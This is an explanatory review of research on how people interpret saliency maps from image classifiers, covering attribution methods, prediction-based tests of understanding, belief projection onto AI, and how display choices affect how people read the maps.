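# How people update their beliefs about an AI model from saliency maps

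## What a saliency map shows and how understanding of a model is tested

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input influenced a model's output. For a photograph that an image classifier has labelled "lighthouse", the map is usually a coloured overlay, with red over the regions that counted most towards the label and blue over the rest. The algorithm that computes the map is called an attribution method. Developers hope that saliency maps will teach people how a model works and when it fails, and researchers have run many experiments to test this. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 of these studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found benefits in some, no effect in many and harm in others. Many of the experiments explained image models that are now old, such as ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, so their findings about people are of more interest today than their findings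 about the models.

The models in question are black boxes. Anyone can put in a picture and read the label, but the model computes that label through layers of non-linear arithmetic that nobody can follow by inspection. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the term for a classifier that gives no detailed information about why it reached a decision. The term has a narrower use for attribution methods, where a black-box method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and a white-box method also needs its internals.

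### Three ways to compute a map

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, is a black-box method. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the picture many times over and record how the model's score for a class changes. To make each mask they take a coarse grid, switch every cell on or off at random, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. (Masking single pixels independently would need far more samples, and small pixel changes can throw a classifier's score about.) The importance of a pixel is then the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

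S(pixel) = E[ f(image × mask) | the mask shows the pixel ]

where f is the model's score and E the average over masks. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still covers RISE among the methods for explaining object detectors.

Suppose, for example, that an image has two patches, A and B, and each is visible in half the masks, independently of the other. Four masks are then equally likely, showing both patches, A alone, B alone or neither. If the model's score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0 with neither, the mean score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 when A is visible and (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5 when B is visible. RISE therefore colours A as more important than B.

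Patch B earns a score of only 0.1 by itself, and adding it to A raises the score by the same 0.1. B has a value of 0.5 because A is also visible in one of the two masks that show B, and A accounts for most of the score there. The values therefore rank the patches but are not shares of the score; they add up to 1.35, while the model's score for the whole picture is 0.9. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes occlusion analysis as a separate family of methods. Occlusion analysis covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the score, which would give 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B.

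Grad-CAM is a white-box method for convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records where in the picture the filter responded. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, which measures how much the score would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. They average the gradient over the grid to get one weight per feature map. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. For VGG, a network of that period, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass forward through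 the network and part of a pass back.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, distributes a network's output score back to the input pixels one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total constant. For example, if a neuron has relevance 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. Each pixel ends up with a share of the score, which is positive if the pixel counted for the class and negative if it counted against it. Bach and colleagues define the method by these constraints rather than by a single formula, so it has several versions.

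A red patch represents an average score in RISE, a weighted filter response in Grad-CAM, and a portion of the output in relevance propagation. Viewers cannot tell from the colours which of these quantities a map shows.

### What a viewer can infer from a map

Every map of this sort is what Samek and colleagues call local, meaning that it concerns one output for one input and does not describe the model's behaviour in general. It shows where the evidence lies in that one case, but not what the model does with that evidence, a limit that Müller also stresses.

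In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 mistakenly detects a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" is red over the one black sheep. A viewer can conclude that the black sheep supplied the evidence for the cow label, but not why it did. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have held few black sheep, which is reasonable, but the map does not confirm it. The colour of the fleece and the shape of the head are in the same part of the picture, so a model that used either would produce much the same red area.

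The two-patch case makes this exact. Take a second model that scores 1.0 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B and 0.7 with both. Its RISE values are again 0.85 and 0.5. In the first model, patch B adds 0.1 to the evidence from A; in the second, it takes 0.3 away. The maps are identical, and yet covering B would lower one score and raise the other. (All of this supposes a faithful map, one that reflects what really drives the output, and not merely a plausible one, which marks what a person would have marked.)

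### Beliefs about a model, and levels of understanding

Viewers add what they conclude from saliency maps to their mental model, a working picture of what a system does and why, which they use to predict its behaviour. A mental model includes two kinds of belief. Performance beliefs are about how often, and on which inputs, the system is right, such as "it mislabels barns that have weathervanes". Strategy beliefs are about which features the system uses to reach its output, such as "it goes by the thin upright object on the roof". A person can have one kind without the other. An engineer may know from test results that a classifier is right nine times in ten without knowing how it works, and someone who knows which feature it uses may not know how often that feature leads to a wrong answer.

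Understanding also has levels, and Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them separately in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*. Their model was YOLOv5s, an object detector from 2020, which had to find vehicles in street scenes.

- Feature-level understanding is knowing which parts of an input affect the output. The experimenters covered part of a correctly detected vehicle with coloured noise and asked whether the model's output would change.
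- Instance-level understanding is knowing what the model will do with a particular input. Participants clicked on the vehicles that they thought the model would find and on the other objects that they thought it would mistake for vehicles.
- System-level understanding is knowing how well the model performs overall. Qi and colleagues worked out from the clicks what performance each participant was predicting, image by image, and compared it with the model's real performance.

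The system-level comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions in two lists of numbers match. This measure is lenient, because a participant who estimated the share of vehicles found at half its true value for every image would still get a perfect score.

### Prediction as a test

All these tests involve prediction, an idea that goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would lead to a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this second task by having the experimenter change the input and the person predict the model's new output.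 Their version is easier to run on a large scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses it. In that study, the predictor guesses a language model's answer to a changed question, once without an explanation and once with one.

The basic score is fidelity, the share of cases in which a person's prediction matches the model's actual output. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) split fidelity into sensitivity, which covers the cases the model gets right, and specificity, which covers the cases it gets wrong. They also distinguish fidelity from the person's own accuracy in naming the pictures.

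Suppose ten pictures each show a barn or a flagpole, and a participant must choose which of two labels the model gave each one, the true label or a wrong one (the foil). The model labels four pictures correctly and six wrongly. One participant recognises all ten and expects the model to decide as she would (belief projection), so she always picks the true label. Her own accuracy is 100%, but she predicts all four of the model's correct labels and none of its six errors, which gives a fidelity of 40%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Random guessing would give an average fidelity of 50%. Another participant has noticed that the model tends to answer "flagpole" whenever something thin and upright is in view. He predicts three of the four correct labels and four of the six errors, which gives a fidelity of 70%, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 67%.

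Fidelity by itself depends heavily on the mix of cases, since

fidelity = (share right × sensitivity) + (share wrong × specificity).

If the model had labelled nine of the ten pictures correctly, the first participant's fidelity would have been 90%, and she would have known no more about the model than before. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was right on half of them, and told participants so. They showed explanations only for examples outside the test, because some explanations reveal the model's output. Participants made predictions both before and after seeing explanations, so that the difference measured the effect of the explanations alone. They also had to answer every item, including those the explanations didn't help with.

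Under these conditions, most of the effects were too small or too uncertain to detect. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using small neural networks that classified film reviews and personal income records. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single input and lists the most influential features with their weights, which makes it similar to a saliency map, but for words and tables. LIME raised the accuracy of the students' predictions by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, on the income records and by 1 point, give or take 10, on the film reviews. With intervals this wide, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

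The argument for testing understanding through prediction is that predictions can be checked against what the model does. Hase and Bansal hold that people who can predict a model's behavior on new inputs have shown some grasp of why it behaves that way. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that lay participants can do such simplified tasks, so a study does not need doctors or engineers doing their real work. People's own reports of understanding are even easier to collect, but they have a poor record. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This result gives no reason to rely on the ratings, though it does not prove that they are uninformative.

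In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a sharper divergence between reported understanding and performance. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. For half of the plates, the advice came with four pictures of similar plates, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The 65 people who saw both reported understanding the AI equally well either way, and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% of the time with the lists.

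A person can predict a model's outputs correctly while being wrong about its strategy. If every cow in a test stands on grass, a person who thinks the model recognises the animal and a person who thinks it recognises the grass will make the same predictions, so forward simulation cannot tell them apart. A counterfactual item, such as the same cow on a beach, can tell them apart, provided the experimenter thinks of it. Forward tests also depend on memory. By the prediction round, some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples.

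Some recent work tests explanations without human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to make the predictions instead, because earlier work found that such scores correlate with human judgements of usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) objects that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. Even a good automated predictor would not show what a person comes to believe after seeing the same explanation.

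The most serious doubt about prediction tasks is that they make people study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their food study with 183 other participants, who had to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the plate. In this version 62% preferred the example pictures, reversing the preference found in the decision task. The two kinds of explanation led to equally good predictions, even where the explanation contained errors, so the prediction results would not have revealed the 15-point gap that appeared when people made the decisions themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the explanations in the decision task also revealed the AI's answer, and neither kind was a saliency map. A small follow-up is consistent with attention causing the difference. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made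 them engage with the explanations, 8 preferred the example pictures, as in the prediction task.

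## What people expect of a model before they see an explanation

People already have expectations of a model when they first see a saliency map, and the map can change them. For image classifiers, the best-studied expectation is that the model will decide as the viewer would, which is called belief projection.

The idea comes from research on how people predict one another. Yang and colleagues trace it partly to the philosopher Robert Gordon, who argued in 1986 that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. On this view, people start from their own judgements when predicting someone else's. They don't do this when predicting a mechanism, such as how far a ball will roll.

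People may project their own answers onto a classifier, even though it is a mechanism, for two reasons. First, people treat computers partly as social beings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) cites studies by Reeves, Nass and Moon, from 1996 and 2000, which found that people apply social habits to technology while knowing that it is not human. Second, predicting an unfamiliar system is hard, and one's own answer is the easiest to fall back on. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) makes projection the starting point of a Bayesian model of how people learn from explanations.

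### The 2021 prediction experiment

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 631 after dropping those who rushed. Each participant saw 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and predicted which of two labels a "robot" would give each one. The robot was a version of ResNet-50 with a different final layer. The experimenters told participants that it sometimes made mistakes, but not how often. They gave no feedback after each answer, so participants could not learn to predict the robot's labels by trial and error.

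The model had labelled 50 of the pictures correctly and 100 wrongly. For the pictures it got right, the foil was one of the two categories most easily confused with the true one. For the rest, the foil was the model's wrong label.

There were 15 conditions, which differed in three respects:

- The two categories had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw either no examples or two training pictures from each category. The examples were either ones that the experimenters' method rated as helpful or a set that ranged from misleading to helpful.
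- Participants saw either no saliency maps or a map for every picture. The map was a colour overlay or a filter that blurred the unimportant regions.

These options allow 18 combinations, but the experimenters left out the three with neither real names nor examples, where participants could only have guessed. They computed the maps with a method nearly identical to RISE, but used the original ResNet-50 for the maps and the modified version for the labels. Each map therefore shows what supported the label in a model closely related to the one that chose it.

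The study mainly compared a control group, who saw only the picture and the two real names, with a group who also saw helpful examples and maps. The table lists both groups' results alongside those of three imaginary participants. One of these, the perfect projector, always chooses the true label.

| | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect projector | 33% | 100% | 0% |
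| Perfect predictor of the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control group (76 people) | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Examples and maps (66 people) | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

The control group's fidelity was at chance level, but their answers were far from random. They predicted most of the model's correct labels and missed two thirds of its errors, so they most resembled the projector. People who saw examples and maps predicted more of the errors and fewer of the correct labels. They also differed more from one another, so the explanations changed some people's predictions much more than others'.

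The control group did not perfectly project their own judgments onto the model, though. Given two labels, they chose the true one for 85% of the pictures the model got right and 67% of those it got wrong. Part of that difference may come from insight into the model's weak points, and part may arise because pictures that are hard for a classifier are also harder for people. The data cannot separate these explanations, because Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought each picture showed. They used the true label as a stand-in because people generally do well on ImageNet.

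### Separating the maps from the examples

The 15 conditions varied maps and examples independently, so Yang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each separately. Maps raised the odds of predicting a model error by about 54% and cut the odds of predicting a correct label by about 43%. At the control group's rates, this means specificity rises by roughly 10 percentage points and sensitivity falls by 8 or 9. The two styles of map had similar effects.

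Showing examples made no detectable difference on average, whether the model was right or wrong. But among the people who saw examples, those who saw helpful ones had roughly twice the odds of predicting the model's correct labels, though they were not clearly better at predicting its errors. So the maps account for most of the improvement in predicting errors.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, repeated the comparison with standard photographs and with natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Maps and examples both helped people catch errors, and maps helped more, but the benefits were not additive when people saw both.

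Yang and colleagues suggest that maps expose errors by showing that the model relied on parts of the picture that make no sense for the label. For example, on a photograph of a barn that the model labelled "flagpole", the map marks the weathervane more than the building. Maps might also simply make people more suspicious. Suppose a control participant learned nothing about the model but began choosing the foil wherever she already felt least sure. The standard model of signal detection assumes that her confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong cases. Under that model, lowering her sensitivity from 85.3% to 78.9% would by itself raise her specificity from 32.5% to about 42%. The group with explanations reached 44.0% (95% confidence interval 39.7% to 48.4%). This is a rough calculation from group averages, not a result of the study, but it means that added suspicion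 could explain most of the change.

### Why the model's error rate matters

The experiment had twice as many errors as correct labels, and this mix favoured the explanations. What follows is the author's arithmetic on the published rates. If a model errs on a share e of cases, and sensitivity and specificity stay as they were in the experiment, the explanations change overall fidelity by

e × (44.0 − 32.5) − (1 − e) × (85.3 − 78.9) percentage points.

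The first part is the gain on errors, and the second is the loss on correct labels. They are equal when the error rate e is about 36%. Below that rate, the explanations make people's predictions worse overall. For a model that errs on 20% of cases, fidelity falls from about 75% without explanations to 72% with them. A person who always chose the true label would score 80%, higher than either group.

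If a model misclassified 200 of 1,000 pictures, people with explanations would predict about 88 of the errors, compared with 65 for people without. They would also wrongly expect an error on about 169 of the 800 pictures it classified correctly, compared with 118. Catching 23 more errors might be worth 51 more false alarms to someone who has to find a dangerous fault, but probably not to someone deciding when to rely on a good classifier.

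The 36% threshold is approximate, since the sensitivity of the group with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 85%. It also rests on the strong assumption that the rates are fixed. Yang and colleagues drew their pictures from categories that were very easy for the model, very hard for it, or easily confused with these. The model would make different errors on an ordinary batch of photographs, and people might find those errors easier or harder to anticipate.

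### Is it really projection?

The control group's results have at least two other possible explanations. People may have trusted the AI to be accurate without assuming that it works the way they do. Or they may have answered the easier question "what is this?" instead of predicting the model's output.

The low specificity is compatible with a modest belief in the model's accuracy, because anyone who thinks the model is right more than half the time, and cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, scores best by choosing the true label every time. Some participants may well have stopped thinking about the robot and answered the easier question instead, since they were paid $2.50 to get through 150 pictures in about 15 minutes, or six seconds each.

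Yang and colleagues base much of their case for projection on familiarity. They scored each category pair's familiarity as the share of seven other people who said they could match the two labels to the pictures. If participants project, they should expect the model to be right where they find the task easy themselves. They should then predict the model's answers better on familiar pairs than on unfamiliar ones when the model is right, and worse when it is wrong.

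Across all 631 participants, not just the control group, the odds of predicting a correct label were three times as high for pairs that all seven raters could match as for pairs that none could. The odds of predicting an error were about 60% lower. These results are closely tied because the task had only two choices. If people choose the true label more often for familiar pairs, they will do better on the model's correct answers and worse on its errors, so the results are not two separate confirmations.

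This pattern rules out careless clicking, but it is consistent with three other explanations: people may trust the AI completely, project their own judgment onto it, or only be answering "what is this?". Complete trust would lead people to choose the true label equally often for familiar and unfamiliar pairs only if they knew what every picture showed. They don't always know, and the familiarity score measures whether they do. Someone who trusts the AI completely and can tell a barn from a flagpole, but not a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier, would choose the true label every time for the first pair and half the time for the second, where she has to guess. Someone who projects, or who is only answering "what is this?", would choose the same way.

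Saliency maps and examples both weakened the link between familiarity and people's predictions. Yang and colleagues take this as their most compelling evidence that explanations help people separate their own answer from the model's. It counts somewhat against the reading that people were just answering "what is this?" themselves, since they would then have no obvious reason to care which regions affected the model's answer. But the maps also changed what people could see. If a map blurs a barn and leaves its weathervane sharp, a person might answer "flagpole" without thinking about the model.

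A better test would tell people what the picture shows, so that they can't mistake the question for "what is this?". *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) did this by showing participants labelled pictures and asking them to predict whether a classifier would get each one right. If people also expect more errors on the pictures they find hard, uniform trust can't explain their predictions either.

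### Evidence from language models

Two studies of language models come closer to separating projection from trust. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked 911 participants to predict the success of ChatGPT (version 3.5) on problems from an international school mathematics test, and 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong.

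Both the group predicting ChatGPT's success and the group predicting a person's expected less success on problems that humans find harder. The slope was −0.32 for ChatGPT and −0.65 for a person, so people applied human difficulty to the AI about half as strongly. ChatGPT's actual success was not correlated with human difficulty. It solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for the average person, but did worse than people on the easy ones. If people had trusted ChatGPT equally on every problem, the slope would have been zero. Participants also could not have been answering the mathematics question instead, because they were predicting success directly. The study shows that people project a general sense of what is difficult, but not that they project their own particular answers.

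He and colleagues tested whether people do that too. In January 2025 they had 300 people make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to bet. Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most of these decisions have no correct answer, so people can't predict the chatbot's choices just from believing that AI is accurate.

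Their model of a person's prediction has two parameters:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how far people project their own choice onto the AI, and r measures the share of the real difference between the AI and people that they foresee. A person with accurate beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Across the nine decisions, ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and r from 0.08 to 0.20.

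In the 100-token gift, for example, participants gave 27 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 49. Participants predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, so they foresaw about a fifth of the difference between its gift and their own. Those who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted.

Participants could have remembered their earlier choices and repeated them as predictions. To check this, He and colleagues asked for predictions about a gift of 200 tokens, a choice no participant had faced. People who had been generous in the other gift decisions again predicted a more generous AI, while their betting choices explained much less of these predictions. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants instead of an AI. On average, people projected their own choices onto the AI 87% as strongly as onto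 other people.

These results are good evidence that people project onto AI as they do onto each other, although trust may also contribute. Someone who thinks 30 tokens is the sensible gift may expect a competent assistant to agree. The participants also knew that the AI was acting for a user, and may have imagined themselves as that user. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI projected much less or predicted more accurately, so wider use of chatbots since 2021 has probably not eliminated the effect.

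People have some sense of how machines differ from them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, studied pictures that fool classifiers, including nonsense patterns that a network labels as familiar objects. In VentureBeat's *humans can predict how machines misclassify adversarial images* (2019), Firestone said that people "have a good intuition for when a machine will misbehave". *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) put a similar question to untrained observers in five experiments with natural photographs. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites this work as showing that people can often predict when and how an AI will misclassify a picture, but adds that some errors still defy expectation. Nonsense patterns may make it easier to think about the machine, because viewers have no obvious answer of their own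 to project onto it. Projection misleads people most when a picture does have an obvious answer, as the barn does.

### How competent people expect AI to be

Besides projection, people have beliefs about how well a model will perform, and recent studies suggest that these are often too favourable. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants estimated how long 24 tasks would take them with and without help. They expected help from an AI to speed up 18 tasks, and help from another person to speed up only 5. AI help actually saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on the easy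 ones. Such high expectations make it more likely that trust, as well as projection, contributed to the control group's results in 2021.

People also differ in how much they expect of a model. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right. Those who generally trusted automation more gave higher estimates, as did those who knew more about AI. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investments. Those who believed the predictions attributed to AI also tended to believe the ones attributed to astrology.

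First expectations matter because they change slowly. Biswas and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and showed participants the right answer after every trial. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried their opinion over to the next task, where the AI's accuracy was quite different. For every 10 points higher a person's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Yang and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, so people could correct a mistaken first impression of the robot only from the explanations or the pictures themselves.

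How a system is described can also affect these expectations. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people expect more of human-like interfaces than of machine-like ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a human-like presentation also affects what people learn from experience. They had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems, each to either an AI that did better on the hard ones or humans who did better on the easy ones. For about half of the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers; for the rest, it was a "black box" described in neutral terms. At the end, 34% of those given the human-like AI wrongly chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those given the black box. Yang and colleagues called their classifier a robot, and told people who saw maps that the highlights showed where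 it was "looking". This wording may have encouraged participants to think of the classifier as another viewer, but no group in the experiment saw a neutral description for comparison.

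## How people read a saliency map

A saliency map can correct a mistaken expectation only if people understand what it shows. They have to look at it, translate its colours into degrees of importance, recognise what lies in the marked region and guess why that region mattered. People can go wrong at each step, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that, contrary to their assumption, many participants did not read the explanations they were given. They analysed data from 283 people who used tables of grades, fees and family background to predict which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, a participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how important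 each table entry was, shown as red and green highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text. The highlighted table is the closest of these to a saliency map.

In the second round of the study, the experimenters hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. Spillner and colleagues say the instruction was too well hidden, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Response times are better evidence of how people read the explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on their final choice in 45% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, so speed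 was not a sign of carelessness.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people have little interest in an explanation when the AI's answer doesn't surprise them. If the same is true of saliency maps, viewers will study the map only when a label looks wrong. They would then tend to miss cases where a model gives the right label for a bad reason. Prediction experiments like that of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because participants don't see the model's label, so they can't use it to decide whether to study the map.

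The format of an explanation also affected people's choices, even when the content was the same. Among participants with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and about 5 times as high with the bar chart. The highlighted table had no clear effect. But people in this group who read the text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). These percentages are descriptive, but they suggest that the text persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

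### From colour to importance

How well people decode colour is easiest to measure when the explanation covers text, because each word has a single shade. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 people 150 short English reviews with the words shaded in red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to a model that judged the review's sentiment. The shades were random, so there was no model behaviour to discover. If participants had read only the colours, no other property of the words would have affected their ratings.

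Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other properties mattered. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect in each study.

| | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, real scores |
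|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late in the experiment the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shade compared with other words in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
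| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words got lower ratings in longer sentences and when the surrounding words were darker. Ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same shade, which suggests that participants' ratings partly reflected their own views of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would be important.

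This last effect, which Schuff and colleagues treat as a bias, isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who doubts that the colours reflect the model has good reason to give some weight to prior expectations, and in this study the doubt was justified. Either way, people's expectations about the model affect how they read an explanation, as well as what they conclude from it.

The effect of word length is more likely to come from the area of colour than from expectations about meaning. A long word has a larger patch of colour, but it also tends to carry more meaning, so people may expect it to matter more. In the third study, participants also saw some explanations as bar charts, which gave every word the same amount of space, and the effect disappeared. An expectation about meaning should have affected how they read the bar charts too.

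Schuff and colleagues also tried correcting the colours. They used the first study's ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. This removed the upward drift over the course of the experiment, but word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way. Neither the bars nor the new colours removed most of the other effects, including the influence of neighbouring shades.

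Researchers often rescale each saliency map so that its highest value is 1. The deepest red then marks the most important spot in that picture, even if the evidence there was weak, so viewers can't compare the reds on two maps rescaled this way.

### How the display changes the apparent fit

On a photograph, viewers also have to judge where the important region begins and ends. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) had 90 people judge whether Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 fitted an object outlined in the picture. Each participant saw 60 maps, each in nine versions that differed only in the range of importance values shown, and ticked every version they thought captured the object. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and the rest saw masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold.

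The experimenters chose maps that fit the object imperfectly. Some covered at least three quarters of the object, but at least three quarters of the marked region lay outside it. Others lay mostly inside the object but missed most of it. On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map was too large and 2.4 when it was too small. When the map was too large, they accepted more versions if they saw contours (4.2) or heatmaps (3.9) than if they saw masks (2.6).

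Contours and heatmaps let viewers discount the paler regions, while a mask shows everything above the threshold the same way. In one example, a map marked the upper and lower body of a polar bear more strongly than its waist, so some of the masks cut the bear in two. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions, but one who saw masks accepted only three. People were also less willing to accept maps with complicated, scattered patterns.

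These results suggest how a viewer could miss a model's reliance on the background. If a map covers both a boat and the water around it, a lenient viewer may conclude that the model recognised the boat, although the water could have supplied most of the evidence. The experiment did not test this, because Zhao and colleagues designed the task to exclude expectations about the model. It did show that a designer can change how well a map appears to fit without changing the model. When a map was too large, participants preferred versions with a higher threshold, which shrinks the marked region.

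### Naming what the map marks

Viewers who have found the important region still need to recognise what is in it. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this with 24 participants in Dresden in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. Each trial began with a word, such as "desert", followed by a photograph in which only the most important 5% was visible. Participants pressed one key if the fragment matched the word and another if it didn't. The 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields.

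Each photograph had four versions, with fragments from different sources. Two used data from 25 people in an earlier study, one based on their eye movements as they classified the pictures and the other on outlines they drew around the most relevant area. The other two used maps of ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. One map was made with Grad-CAM and the other with XRAI, which divides a picture into regions and scores each one by the importance of its pixels. The table gives the average response times in milliseconds.

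| | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 881 | 980 | 1,006 |
| Drawn outlines | 850 | 985 | 974 |
| Grad-CAM | 980 | 938 | 987 |
| XRAI | 962 | 1,210 | 1,141 |

People recognised lighthouses and windmills faster from the human selections than from either machine map. For indoor scenes and landscapes, they were as fast with Grad-CAM as with the human selections, and slowest with XRAI. Müller and colleagues also measured errors and, in another experiment, collected ratings. They conclude that Grad-CAM is easy to interpret for scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and that the reverse is true of XRAI.

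This task measures legibility, or how easily people can tell what a map marks, rather than their beliefs about the model. Participants never predicted the model's labels and could have done the whole task without knowing a model was involved.

A map can be hard to read and still be informative. Müller and colleagues noticed that XRAI had marked a window to explain the label "dining room". People who see only a window will struggle to tell a dining room from an office. But if the model did rely on the window, the map is faithful, and someone who saw it alongside the whole photograph could learn something true and unexpected about the model. If the model relied on the table instead, the map is wrong. We can't tell from people's response times which object the model relied on.

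Müller and colleagues tested ResNet-152 on the same fragments and found that the machine maps that were easy for participants to interpret were largely the same ones that were easy for the model. This suggests that the illegible maps often left out what the model needed. However, a photograph that is 95% black is very different from the pictures the model was trained on, so the model's failures on these fragments are hard to interpret.

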